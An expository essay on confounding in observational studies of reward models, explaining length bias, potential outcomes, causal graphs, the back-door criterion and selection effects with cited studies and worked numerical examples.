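# Confounding in observational studies of language models and reward

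## Reward, attributes and the claim that one causes the other

Companies that build chat assistants train them partly on reward, a number that a second model computes to predict how much people would like an answer. Researchers want to know which properties of an answer raise that number. The easiest way to investigate is to collect existing answers and their scores, then see which properties go with high scores. This is an observational analysis, because the analyst never sets the property whose effect is in question. Its characteristic error is confounding, in which a common cause of the property and the score (a confounder) makes them rise and fall together even when neither affects the other. Such causes are common in text. For example, a writer who knows the subject tends to produce an answer that is longer, better organised and more often correct.

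Length is the standard example of an attribute that correlates with reward. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained a reward model on WebGPT, a dataset of human comparisons between long answers to open-ended questions. They then had a language model write eight answers to each question and correlated the answers' length with their reward. The average correlation was 0.72, where 1 is a perfect correlation. More recent papers report the same pattern. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists high scores for long responses, regardless of their helpfulness, among the known faults of reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.37 between length and reward in models whose training was meant to eliminate length bias.

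The claim that a reward model rewards length is different from the observation that longer answers score higher. An analyst who sees the correlation will naturally infer the causal claim, and may be right. Stating exactly how the two differ requires some additional concepts.

### From preference labels to a trained policy

Reward models learn from preference labels, which record which of two responses a person (or sometimes a judging model) preferred. Developers ask for comparisons because most people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from the PRISM dataset. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model replied only "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, warned that political positions change and advised checking a recent source. The user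 preferred the second answer, which was more up to date, longer and more cautious, but the label doesn't record which of these differences mattered.

To get from labels to numbers, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has some hidden value r(x, y) for the person judging, and that the probability of preferring y to y′ depends only on the difference in value:

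P(y preferred to y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function. Two responses of equal value give a probability of one half, a gap in value of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. The reward model is typically a pretrained language model whose output layer has been replaced with one that returns a single number, R(x, y). Training adjusts the model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible under the formula, with R in place of r.

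The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding a constant to every reward for one prompt does not change the result. A score of 4.2 therefore means little by itself, and an analyst who pools scores from many prompts may be comparing arbitrary offsets between prompts. This is a reason to compare responses to the same prompt where possible, as Singhal and colleagues did.

The policy is the language model that developers then train to produce responses with high reward. They maximise average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference policy, usually the same model as it stood before this stage. The penalty is there because an imperfect reward model has weaknesses, and unrestrained training finds them. This objective has a known optimum, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, write as

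π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / β)

Here π_ref is the reference policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. The formula multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales the results to sum to one. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, start from the same objective but skip the separate reward model and fit the policy directly to the labels.

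### Three outcomes under one phrase

"Length is rewarded" can mean that people prefer longer outputs, that the reward model scores them higher, or that the policy produces them after training. Singhal and colleagues measured all three on WebGPT, then repeated the measurements on two datasets that use upvotes or automatically generated labels in place of human judges.

| Dataset and source of labels | How often the longer answer has the preference label | Correlation of length and reward | Mean output length before and after training, in tokens |
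|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (human judges) | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 |
| Stack (upvotes on technical answers) | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 |
| RLCD (automatically generated dialogues) | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 |

(A token is a word or part of a word.) The columns use different scales, so 0.72 and 55.7% can't be compared directly, but the rankings within each column can. WebGPT has the weakest lean towards length in its labels, but the strongest correlation in its scores and the largest growth in its outputs. Someone who knew only the labels would have expected WebGPT to show the least length bias of the three.

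Part of the gap between labels and scores seems to arise during reward model training. Singhal and colleagues tracked the difference between the model's scores for the two answers in each training pair and found that it stayed close to zero for most pairs. When the model scored one answer much higher, that answer was usually the longer one, even among wrong predictions. A small number of easy examples in which the longer answer was labeled as better may have had a disproportionate influence on the model.

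The gap between scores and behaviour has a different source, and it follows from the formula for the optimal policy. Let W be an attribute, meaning a describable property of a response, with W = 1 when the response has it and W = 0 when it does not. For a given prompt, the change in how often the policy produces W is

E_π*[W] − E_ref[W] = Cov_ref(W, e^(R/β)) / E_ref[e^(R/β)]

where the subscript "ref" means an average over the reference policy's responses to that prompt. The numerator is a covariance. So W becomes more common whenever it accompanies high reward among the responses the reference policy already gives, and this is true even if the reward model's score does not depend on W at all. If correct answers happen to be long, training for correctness will lengthen the output. The growth from 100 to 230 tokens is thus no proof that the reward model rewards length either.

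An attribute can also have a large effect on the score and never show up in the policy, because the reference policy's outputs hardly vary in it. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, a method for measuring what reward models respond to, concede that an effect on the score does not establish how a model trained on that score will behave. In an example from Lamparth and colleagues, a penalty on length alone shortened a policy's answers but also made the policy overconfident.

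### The same question inside the model

Researchers often make similar claims about the inner workings of language models. A language model computes in layers, and each layer turns the previous layer's numbers into a new list of numbers, called an activation. A probe is a simple classifier, or just a direction, that researchers fit to activations to detect whether a concept is present, such as whether the model is about to refuse a request. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses activations as many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature will match something a person can name.

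Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that neither probes nor sparse autoencoders show that a model uses a concept to produce its behaviour. An accurate probe for refusal shows that refusal can be decoded from the layer being probed, and a sparse autoencoder gives a compact description that reconstructs the activations well. But an earlier layer may encode something else that drives both the activation and the refusal. An internal feature and a behaviour can therefore be confounded in the same way as length and reward.

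### What "causes" would have to mean

Statisticians use potential outcomes to make causal claims precise. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) explains the idea with a job-training programme. Each person has two potential outcomes, employment with the programme and employment without it, and the programme's effect on that person is the difference between them. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person. People with more education or motivation are more likely to enrol and also more likely to find work without the programme, so comparing those who enrolled with those who did not gives a wrong estimate of the programme's effect.

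For reward, the comparison that analysts usually make is the naive difference

E[R | W = 1] − E[R | W = 0]

which is the average score of responses that have the attribute minus the average score of those that lack it. The causal quantity is the average treatment effect,

E[R(Y(1)) − R(Y(0))]

where Y(1) is a response with the attribute and Y(0) is the same response without it, alike in everything that the attribute does not itself bring about. (The prompt is the same in both terms and drops out of the notation.) A quantity of this kind, fixed before anyone chooses a method for estimating it, is an estimand.

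A dataset normally contains only one of the two responses. It has the 400-word answer that some model wrote, but not the 100-word answer that would have been the same in other respects. A doctor cannot find out how a treated patient would have fared untreated. A reward model, however, can score any text at any time, so the analyst lacks only the text Y(0) and can score it as soon as someone writes it. With human preferences, the analyst lacks the judgment as well as the text, because a person who compared one pair of responses has not judged the pairs they never saw.

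In Reber and colleagues' example of how the naive difference goes wrong, the negative film reviews in a dataset also contain more typos. To use invented numbers, suppose that 60% of the negative reviews but only 10% of the positive ones are sloppily typed, and that a reward model subtracts 2 points for sloppy typing and its score depends on nothing else. Positive reviews then average −0.2 and negative ones −1.2, so the naive difference is one point in favour of positive sentiment, although the treatment effect of sentiment is zero. Collecting more reviews from the same source would make the estimate more precise but no less biased. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) make the same point about automated judges in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*. If a judge systematically favours long responses and no unbiased labels exist, collecting more of its verdicts makes the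 estimate more precise without removing the bias.

The formula's potential outcomes also require a well-defined treatment. Wang and colleagues cite obesity as a classic failure, since "making someone obese" doesn't refer to any single intervention. "Making an answer longer" is ambiguous in the same way. One can repeat the conclusion, add a worked example or pad every sentence, and there is little reason to expect all three to have the same effect. Reber and colleagues regard some of this ambiguity as unavoidable and try to reduce it by stating in words which change they mean. They also separate the average effect among responses that already have the attribute from the average effect among those that lack it. Shortening long answers and lengthening short ones could change reward by quite different amounts.

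### Causal graphs and the do-operator

A causal graph shows which variables may affect which others. Each variable is a node, an arrow from A to B means that A may affect B directly, and no path along the arrows returns to its starting point. The strong assumptions are in the missing arrows, because leaving one out asserts that there is no direct effect. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) uses a causal graph to describe how a preference label is produced. Arrows run from the prompt to the two responses, from the prompt and each response to the value that the person privately places on that response, and from the two values to the label. No arrow runs directly from a response to the label, so anyone who uses the graph assumes that a response can affect the choice only through its perceived value.

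For a single response and a reward model that has finished training, a minimal graph is

W → Y → R

with the attribute shaping the text and the text determining the score. The prompt X has arrows into all three. A route that follows the arrows forward, like the one from W through Y to R, carries a causal effect. Other routes can carry correlation without any effect, as when the prompt influences both W and R.

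The do-operator, written do(W = 1), sets W to 1 from outside, deleting every arrow into W and leaving the rest of the graph unchanged. In the job-training case, this means assigning people to the programme instead of letting them enrol. P(R | W = 1) describes the scores of responses that happen to be long, while P(R | do(W = 1)) describes the scores there would be if someone made the responses long, regardless of prompt or writer. The average treatment effect is the mean of R under do(W = 1) minus its mean under do(W = 0).

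Wang and colleagues warn that real systems can violate the assumption that an intervention leaves everything else unchanged, for example when patients change their habits because they know they are being treated. A trained reward model is less prone to this problem because its parameters stay the same whichever text it receives. The difficulty comes earlier, in producing a text in which only W has changed.

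### Association, intervention, counterfactual

"Length matters" can mean three things, depending on what the speaker needs to know. Someone sorting logged answers by score may only want to know whether length and score are correlated. An engineer deciding whether to shorten a product's answers needs to know what would happen on average if they were shortened. A court deciding who is to blame needs to know how one particular case would have gone otherwise. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) gives the usual names for these activities, in the same order: seeing, doing and imagining.

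| Level | Typical form | Example about reward |
|---|---|---|
| Association (seeing) | P(R given W = 1) | Do the long answers in this dataset have higher scores than the short ones? |
| Intervention (doing) | P(R given do(W = 1)) | If someone lengthened the answers to these prompts, would the average score rise? |
| Counterfactual (imagining) | The value R would have had under W = 0, given that W was 1 and R was 3.1 | This long answer scored 3.1. What would it have scored if it had been short? |

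Evidence at one level of the causal hierarchy does not by itself support a claim at a higher level. Joshi and colleagues apply this rule to research on model internals, and it holds equally for reward. The correlation of 0.72 is an association, so an analyst needs either an experiment or assumptions about the causal graph to infer that "the reward model rewards length", which is a claim about intervention.

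The difference between an intervention and a counterfactual is easier to miss. Wang and colleagues illustrate it with a bet: you win $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly, you call heads, and you lose. Calling heads wins as often as calling tails, so the effect of the intervention is zero. But on this flip, calling tails would have won you $10,000. Similarly, lengthening answers might raise the score of a terse explanation and lower that of a simple factual reply by the same amount. The average effect would be zero, even though length affected both scores.

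## Confounding, spurious correlation and the graphs that tell them apart

Confounding is a gap between an estimand and the quantity that the data show. It arises when responses that have an attribute also differ from the rest in other ways, which the attribute did not bring about and which affect the score. VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013), in *On the definition of a confounder*, give the usual formal condition for its absence. Applied to reward, it is

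R(Y(w)) ⊥ W | S, for w = 0 and w = 1

where ⊥ means "is statistically independent of" and S is the adjustment set, the variables that the analyst holds fixed. Take helpfulness as the attribute, and compare responses with the same values of S. The condition implies that the helpful and unhelpful ones would have had the same average score if all of them had been helpful, and also if none had. Half of these scores are hypothetical, because each response is either helpful or unhelpful and never both, so an analyst can't confirm the condition without an experiment or strong assumptions about the causal graph. Other fields have their own names for the problem. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* lists omitted variable bias, endogeneity and selection into treatment.

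"Spurious correlation" has two meanings. In statistics and most sciences, according to *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024), it is any correlation that is not causal, whether it comes from chance or from a third variable. Machine learning researchers usually mean that a feature predicts the label in the training data without being a reason for it, so predictions based on the feature fail when the data change. Papers often mix the two meanings. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the machine learning research, opens with the statistical meaning, and *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization* (2024) models a spurious correlation as the product of a hidden common cause, which makes it the same thing as confounding.

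A feature can also predict a label spuriously without a common cause. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes a test in which researchers added the same sycophantic opening to responses in a human preference dataset, with 80% probability for the preferred response and 20% for the rejected one. People had chosen between the responses before the opening was added, so the label influenced the opening and not the other way round. A reward model trained on these data can learn to score responses with the opening higher, and will then make errors where the opening is absent or occurs at random.

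*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) simulates a similar case. The label depends on an object's shape, and the simulation assigns a colour that agrees with the label 98% of the time. A standard classifier was about 99% accurate in training but only 14% accurate on data where the colours were reversed. A classifier that used only shape stayed near 85% on both. Anyone comparing the two on new data from the original source would have wrongly chosen the standard classifier.

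Confounding can occur even when prediction works well. Air pressure is a common cause of barometer readings and storms, so a falling barometer predicts storms reliably from year to year, but moving the needle by hand does not change the weather. Confounding is thus a fault in the answer to a causal question, whereas a spurious correlation in the machine learning sense is a fault in a predictor.

### Causal confusion, and how a reward model acquires a real effect

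A model has causal confusion when it treats a correlate of an outcome as a cause of it. Suppose a model learns from customer-service transcripts in which agents apologise mostly to angry customers. Apologies then predict complaints, in new transcripts too. But a developer who uses the model to choose replies that minimise complaints will get a system that avoids apologising. More transcripts of the same sort won't fix this, but transcripts that include the customer's first message might, because the anger is then visible and the apology adds little to the prediction.

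Reward models are also trained to predict preference labels and then used to guide the training of a policy. Another of Fokoué's simulations shows how this can affect length. A hidden variable, the user's engagement, increases both the quality of a response's content and its length, but human preference depends only on the content. The reward model is a linear regression on the response's length and a noisy measure of its content, and it gives length a weight of about 0.53. Adding a unit of length without changing the content therefore raises the score by about 0.53 but doesn't change human preference.

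Length gets a nonzero weight because the measure of content is noisy. A long response probably has better content than the measure indicates, so including length makes the regression's predictions more accurate. If the measure were exact, length would add no information and its weight would be zero.

In this simulation, length and human preference correlate only because of confounding, but length does cause the trained reward model's score to change. A careful experiment on that model would correctly detect this effect, but it would be a mistake to infer that people like long answers. The simulation doesn't show how much of the length effect in actual reward models arises this way, because the figure of 0.53 depends on how much noise Fokoué added.

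During evaluation, an analyst can make the opposite mistake and conclude that a reward model rewards an attribute it actually ignores, as in Reber and colleagues' example of the sloppily typed film reviews. Retraining the model would not fix this, because the confounding is in the analyst's sample.

### One dataset, three graphs

Suppose an analyst has 1,000 responses and a reward model that gives 1 point to a helpful response and 2 points to a long one.

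| | Long | Short |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 400 responses, score 3 | 100 responses, score 1 |
| Unhelpful | 100 responses, score 2 | 400 responses, score 0 |

Helpful responses average 2.6 and unhelpful ones 0.4, so the naive difference is 2.2. Within both long and short responses, the difference is 1. Whether the effect of helpfulness is 2.2 or 1 depends on how the responses came to be written.

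Length might have come first, for example if the operator imposed a strict word limit on half of the answers and writers with that limit had no room to be helpful. Length is then a common cause of helpfulness and reward, and the effect of helpfulness on reward is 1. If the 500 helpful responses lost their helpfulness but kept their length, their average reward would be 1.6, compared with 0.4 for the unhelpful responses. This gap of 1.2 is the part of the naive difference that comes from confounding.

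Alternatively, helpfulness might increase length, because a writer who covers the exceptions and works through an example needs more words. Length is then a mediator, a variable through which helpfulness affects the score. The total effect of making a response helpful is 2.2, of which 1 is direct and 1.2 comes through the added length.

Or perhaps writers who know the subject produce answers that are both helpful and long, and neither quality causes the other. The effect of helpfulness is then 1 again.

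| How the responses arose | Effect of helpfulness | Effect of length |
|---|---|---|
| Length → helpfulness | 1 | 2.6 in total, 2 direct |
| Helpfulness → length | 2.2 in total, 1 direct | 2 |
| Knowledge → both | 1 | 2 |

In the first two rows, the arrow from helpfulness to length makes length a mediator when we estimate the effect of helpfulness, and makes helpfulness a confounder when we estimate the effect of length.

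The counts and scores are the same in every row, so no statistical test on them could favour one graph over another. Inspecting the reward model wouldn't help either, because its formula is already known and is the same in every row. Choosing between the graphs requires information about the writers. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, makes the same point with two examples that Lindley and Novick published in 1981, which have identical numbers. In one, the third variable is the patient's gender, which a treatment can't change, and the right answer comes from looking at men and women separately. In the other, it is a plant's height, which the treatment affects, and the right answer comes from the combined table.

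Common rules of thumb don't solve this problem. VanderWeele and Shpitser recount that a confounder was traditionally defined as a variable associated with both the exposure and the outcome. Length fits that definition in all three rows. Some applied researchers drop a variable if adjusting for it changes the estimate by less than 10%. Adjusting for length changes the estimate here from 2.2 to 1, so they would not drop it, but in the second row the adjustment makes the estimate worse if the aim is to find the total effect.

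The example also shows that whether a reward model "ignores" an attribute can depend on whether we mean the attribute's total or direct effect. Suppose the reward model gave 2 points for length and none for helpfulness. The naive difference would be 1.2. If length came first, or if knowledge caused both, this difference is entirely due to confounding and helpfulness has no effect. If helpfulness came first, 1.2 is its total causal effect, because making an answer helpful makes it longer and so raises its score. The direct effect is zero in every case. Reber and colleagues define their estimand using pairs of responses that are identical in all aspects except the attribute. If length counts as one of those aspects, their estimand is the direct effect.

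A team that wants to know how scores will change if its writers become more helpful needs the total effect, while a team whose product has a fixed word limit needs the direct effect.

### The back-door criterion

Once the analyst has drawn a graph, there is a mechanical way to check whether an adjustment set removes the confounding. It requires following paths through the graph, including paths that run against the arrows. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, build every path from three patterns:

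- In a chain, A → B → C, the variable B is a mediator. The path carries association, and holding B fixed blocks it.
- In a fork, A ← B → C, the variable B is a common cause. Again the path carries association until the analyst holds B fixed.
- When two arrows meet, A → B ← C, the variable B is a collider, or common effect. This path carries no association unless the analyst holds B, or something that B affects, fixed.

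A back-door path from W to R is one that starts with an arrow pointing into W. An adjustment set S satisfies the back-door criterion if it contains nothing that W affects and if it blocks every back-door path. The effect then follows from the observed data:

E[R | do(W = w)] = Σ_s E[R | W = w, S = s] · P(S = s)

In words, the analyst takes the average score at each value of S, then averages these, weighting each by how common that value is in the whole dataset.

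When length causes helpfulness, there is one back-door path, helpfulness ← length → reward. Length is not an effect of helpfulness, and holding it fixed blocks the path, so S = {length} satisfies the back-door criterion. Half of the responses are long, so the weights in the formula are both 0.5, and it gives 1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.

When helpfulness causes length, no arrow points into helpfulness, so there are no back-door paths to block. The empty set therefore satisfies the back-door criterion, and the naive estimate of 2.2 is correct. Adjusting for length breaks the rule against including effects of W. Cinelli and colleagues call this mistake overcontrol, because it removes part of the effect the analyst wants to measure.

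When knowledge causes both helpfulness and length, the back-door path is helpfulness ← knowledge → length → reward. Holding length fixed blocks this path, even though length is not a common cause of helpfulness and reward and nobody has measured knowledge. VanderWeele and Shpitser would still count length as a confounder, because it belongs to a minimal set of variables that removes the confounding. On a narrower usage, knowledge is the confounder and length is only a variable on the path from knowledge to reward. If knowledge also raised reward by another route, such as by making answers more accurate, adjusting for length would usually reduce the bias without removing it. VanderWeele and Shpitser call such a variable a surrogate confounder.

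Analysts rarely know the whole causal graph, so VanderWeele (2019), in *Principles of confounder selection*, proposes a rule that doesn't require it. The rule adjusts for every variable that causes the exposure, the outcome or both, except instruments, which affect the outcome only through the exposure. It also adjusts for proxies for unmeasured common causes. The rule is meant for variables that precede the exposure. In a medical study, dates usually show which variables those are, but they can't order the helpfulness and length of a response, because both are properties of the same text. Properties of the prompt are safer to adjust for, since the prompt precedes the response. Even so, Cinelli and colleagues describe cases in which a variable that precedes the exposure is a collider between two hidden causes, and adjusting for it introduces bias.

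### Selecting on a common effect

Working with filtered data can introduce the same kind of bias, even if the analyst adjusts for nothing. Suppose that correctness and polish are independent, and that half of all responses are correct and half are polished. Out of 1,000 responses, 250 are correct and polished, 250 are correct but unpolished, 250 are incorrect but polished, and 250 are neither. Someone cleaning the dataset drops the last group as worthless. Every remaining incorrect response is now polished, while only half of the correct ones are, so correctness and polish have a correlation of −0.5 in the filtered data.

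Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for polish and ignores correctness. In the cleaned dataset, incorrect responses average 1 point and correct ones average 0.5, so the reward model appears to penalise correct answers.

Pearl gives the simplest version of this effect. Two coin flips are independent, but once we know that at least one was tails, learning that the first was heads tells us the second was tails. In the reward example, the collider is whether a response stayed in the dataset. The back-door criterion would forbid adjusting for it, since correctness affects it. But the person who cleaned the data has already held it fixed, and leaving it out of a regression doesn't undo that. The analyst can still compare correct and incorrect responses among the polished ones, where the averages are equal and the penalty disappears. The unpolished ones allow no such comparison, because only correct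 responses are left.

Selecting on the score itself causes a similar bias. In the earlier example with 1,000 responses, suppose the dataset includes only those that scored above zero. This removes the 400 short, unhelpful responses and raises the average score for unhelpful responses from 0.4 to 2. The naive difference falls from 2.2 to 0.6, which is less than either the total or the direct effect. Logs are likely to have this problem if a product generates several answers and stores only the one that a reward model ranked highest.

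Adjusting for a mediator can also open a path through a collider. Cinelli and colleagues cite a well-known puzzle from epidemiology. Babies of smokers die more often than other babies, but among babies with low birth weight, they die less often. A plausible explanation is that a low-weight baby whose mother did not smoke must be small for some other reason, such as malnutrition or a birth defect, which can be more dangerous than smoking. Holding length fixed to find the direct effect of helpfulness could cause the same problem. A long, unhelpful answer must be long for some reason other than helpfulness. If that reason is elaborate formatting, and the reward model scores formatting highly, then comparing only long answers will underestimate the effect of helpfulness.

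### What "length bias" refers to

Researchers use "length bias" to mean several things. *One Bias After Another* uses it for the plain rank correlation between length and reward, which is compatible with every graph above. Other authors use the term causally but disagree about the role length plays, and sometimes a single paper assigns length more than one role.

Lamparth and colleagues write that length systematically confounds human preference judgments. This claim is incomplete until someone names the other variable whose effect is confounded, because length cannot confound its own effect. The argument for calling length a confounder is that answers often differ in length for reasons unrelated to their quality, such as a word limit or the habits of a particular model, so if judges respond to length, a fair comparison of quality has to hold it fixed. But when the question is which of two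 models gives better answers, length isn't a confounder, because it is a result of the choice of model.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, conclude that length affects an answer's win rate mainly by adding information. They split answer quality into two parts. Desirability covers properties such as correctness and consistency, and by definition does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer given the question, which they measure as conditional entropy. In their experiments, GPT-4 answered questions under various instructions and then judged the results against its own ordinary answers. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones. If length does work mainly through information, a judge that prefers longer answers may just prefer informative ones, and correcting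 for length removes something that users want.

But some of their results suggest that the arrow runs from information to length. When they pasted the same GPT-4 answer three times in a row, its length tripled, its information mass stayed the same, and it won less than half the time. Answers padded with broad, unrelated detail also did badly. So extra words don't necessarily add information. It seems more natural that having more to convey makes an answer longer, in which case information is a common cause of length and of winning, which would make it a confounder of length's effect rather than a mediator. The test isn't clean because, as Hu and colleagues note, repetition also makes an answer less consistent.

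The choice of reading changes what the numbers mean. Hu and colleagues also describe length as an extraneous factor that confounds evaluation, and they built a benchmark, AdapAlpaca, that compares each answer with a reference answer of similar length. Human judges preferred the concise answers to the usual references 10.8% of the time and the detailed answers 61.6% of the time, a difference of 51 points. With references of similar length, the figures were 29.6% and 56.0%, a difference of 26 points. Someone who regards length as a confounder will say that 51 was inflated and 26 is closer to the truth. Someone who thinks that detail helps partly by making answers longer will say that 51 is the total effect and that matching threw half of it away. (Neither number is exactly an adjusted effect, since matching also changes the opponent that each answer faces.)

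"Length bias" can also mean a direct preference for length, so that the score rises with the word count even when the information does not. Hu and colleagues take it as a sign of length bias that all ten reward models they tested scored detailed answers above ordinary ones and ordinary ones above concise ones, with averages of 4.09, 3.23 and 1.16. But an instruction to be detailed adds information as well as words, so a reward model that responded only to information would produce the same ranking. Disagreement between judges is better evidence. In one of their examples, which asked whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 chose a long-winded answer and people preferred the concise one. This is a single case, but it fits a direct preference for length.

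Even the direction of the preference is uncertain. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* calls length a well-known spurious feature in mathematical reasoning, and reports that standard reward models give lower scores to longer answers in that domain. Its evidence is a plot of average reward against length for responses chosen as the better of a pair. Hard problems tend to have long solutions, and a reward model may score those solutions with less confidence, so difficulty could produce the downward slope even if length has no effect. Restricting the plot to chosen responses also selects on the choice, which both length and quality may have influenced. The plot therefore can't establish that the reward models penalise length, though they may well do so.

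Sometimes the order of events shows whether a variable is a confounder or a mediator. Hu and colleagues compared versions of the TÜLU 2 language model before and after direct preference optimisation. For the largest version, average answer length rose from 184 to 267, and the win rate rose by 8.3 points on the usual benchmark and by 7.0 points on the length-matched one. For the smallest version, the gains were 4.7 and 3.2 points respectively. The training came before the answers, so the added length can only be an effect of the training. Length is therefore a mediator here, and the length-matched gains are a rough guide to what the training achieved apart from making the answers longer.

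## Confounders outside the text: who asks, who judges and when

A preference, rating or vote depends on the answer, but also on who asked for it, who judged it and when. Even a complete description of the text can miss these influences because they come from outside it. If the labels used to train a reward model partly reflect the judge or the day, the model may learn to raise or lower scores for wording that happened to coincide with a particular judge or day.

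In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), crowd workers scored single responses from 1 to 5 while researchers recorded their mouse and eye movements. A model using both text features and these recordings explained only about 5% of the variation in scores. The researchers suspect that some workers score higher than others, and they noticed that workers rarely changed their score within a session. They then asked workers to compare each response with the previous one, and 70% of the annotations favoured the current response. A company that always showed its old model's answer first and its new model's answer second could therefore see the new model win most comparisons even if it were no better. To prevent this, the company would have to randomise the order before collecting the data.

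Judges also want different things. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) examined how much weight people gave to length when they rated a model's answers. At least 24% of participants asked for a longer or more detailed response at some point, and at least 7% asked for a shorter one. Participants who asked for shorter responses more often in their other conversations gave length less weight. The relative priorities participants stated in a survey added no detectable information beyond these requests. The effect of length on preference is therefore an average over people and can change with the sample.

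*Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data* (2020) found that the feedback on a Reddit comment depended on when it was posted, even among replies to the same post. Suppose more people see early comments, which are short because people write them in a hurry. Short comments will then collect more upvotes than long ones in the same thread, even if readers don't care about length. Comparing responses to the same prompt doesn't remove this confounding, but comparing comments posted at about the same time might.

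Another problem with logs of user feedback is that most users never give any. *CausalRM*, by Wang, Pan and colleagues, trains reward models on such feedback and weights each rating by the inverse of the estimated probability that a user would rate that response. If users rate 20% of refusals but only 5% of ordinary answers, for example, each rated refusal counts for 5 responses and each rated answer for 20. This corrects for some kinds of response attracting more ratings than others, but it would not correct for annoyed users being more likely to rate, unless something in the log indicates who was annoyed.

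### What labels have to satisfy

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe preference data as if they came from an experiment in which the responses a person sees are the treatment and the label is the outcome. Let L(x, y, y′) be the potential label, meaning the label a person would record if shown responses y and y′ to prompt x, where 1 means that the person prefers y. To infer anything about labels for texts that a person never saw, an analyst needs three standard assumptions from causal inference.

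The first is consistency, which means that the recorded label is the potential label for the texts shown. It fails if the same texts can amount to different treatments. For example, when workers favour whichever response they saw last, showing y and y′ is two treatments, one for each order.

The second condition is unconfoundedness, as for rewards but applied to labels. It requires L(x, y, y′) ⊥ (X, Y, Y′), where X, Y and Y′ are the texts that a person happened to get. People who saw different texts must not differ in how they would judge any given set of texts. It is enough for this to hold among people with the same measured traits.

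The third is positivity, also called overlap, which requires every combination of prompt and responses to have some chance of appearing in the data.

Together, these assumptions turn a causal quantity into an observable frequency:

P(L(x, y, y′) = 1) = P(L(x, y, y′) = 1 | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′) = P(label = 1 | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′)

The first step uses unconfoundedness to replace everyone's potential labels with those of the people who saw these texts. The second step uses consistency to replace those potential labels with recorded ones. Positivity ensures that the last expression is defined, since nobody can condition on an event that never happens. Statisticians call a causal quantity identified when assumptions allow it to be written in terms of observable data, as they do here.

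For text, positivity doesn't help in practice even where it holds in principle. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens, and a dataset contains almost none of them. Yet reward models have to score responses that nobody has judged. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore add two assumptions about latent factors, which are properties of the text that drive people's choices but aren't listed in the dataset.

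Latent sufficiency means that the texts affect the label only through these factors. If people care only about correctness and clarity, two responses that are equally correct and equally clear are interchangeable, whatever their wording. This lets an analyst learn about a new response from old ones with the same factors. Latent positivity requires every combination of factors, rather than every combination of texts, to have some chance of occurring. With two factors that are each either present or absent, there are only four kinds of response and sixteen kinds of pair, which a dataset can easily cover. Latent positivity lets the analyst separate the factors. If every correct response in the data is also clear, no one can tell from the data alone whether people like correctness or clarity.

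These assumptions make it possible to learn about unseen texts, but two difficulties remain. A reward model still has to discover the factors from raw text, and it might learn a spurious correlation instead. The people who judged one kind of text might also differ from those who judged another, and neither latent assumption can replace unconfoundedness here.

### When the person who asks also judges

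In many datasets, the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, so that person's traits can affect both. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask more technical questions than laypeople and also prefer more technical answers. Expertise is therefore a common cause of the prompt and the label, and the dataset usually doesn't record it.

In a hypothetical example, a service has equal numbers of experts and laypeople. Experts write technical prompts 90% of the time, and laypeople 10%. Given a technical answer and a plain one, experts prefer the technical answer 80% of the time and laypeople 30%, regardless of how the prompt is worded.

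| | Share of prompts that are technical | How often the technical answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 90% | 80% |
| Laypeople | 10% | 30% |

Among technical prompts, 90% come from experts, who prefer the technical answer 80% of the time, and 10% come from non-experts, who prefer it 30% of the time. The technical answer therefore wins 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75% of the time on technical prompts, compared with 35% on plain prompts. Technical wording seems to raise the preference for technical answers by 40 points, but it has no effect. If the service assigned prompts to users at random, the technical answer would win 55% of the time on both kinds of prompt.

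A reward model trained on these data will favour technical answers to technical prompts. This is appropriate for an anonymous user from the same population, because a technical prompt is good evidence of expertise and 75% is the right prediction. But a patient who pastes in a sentence from a lab report will get an answer meant for a doctor, even if the service knows they are a patient.

Frauen and colleagues instead treat the prompt as the confounder and only the pair of responses as the treatment. If a system generates the responses at random for each prompt, comparing responses to the same prompt correctly shows what the people who write that prompt prefer, but not what other people would prefer if they had written it. The two accounts are compatible because they concern different populations. An analyst who reports that users prefer technical answers to technical questions should say whether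 this means the users who ask those questions or all users.

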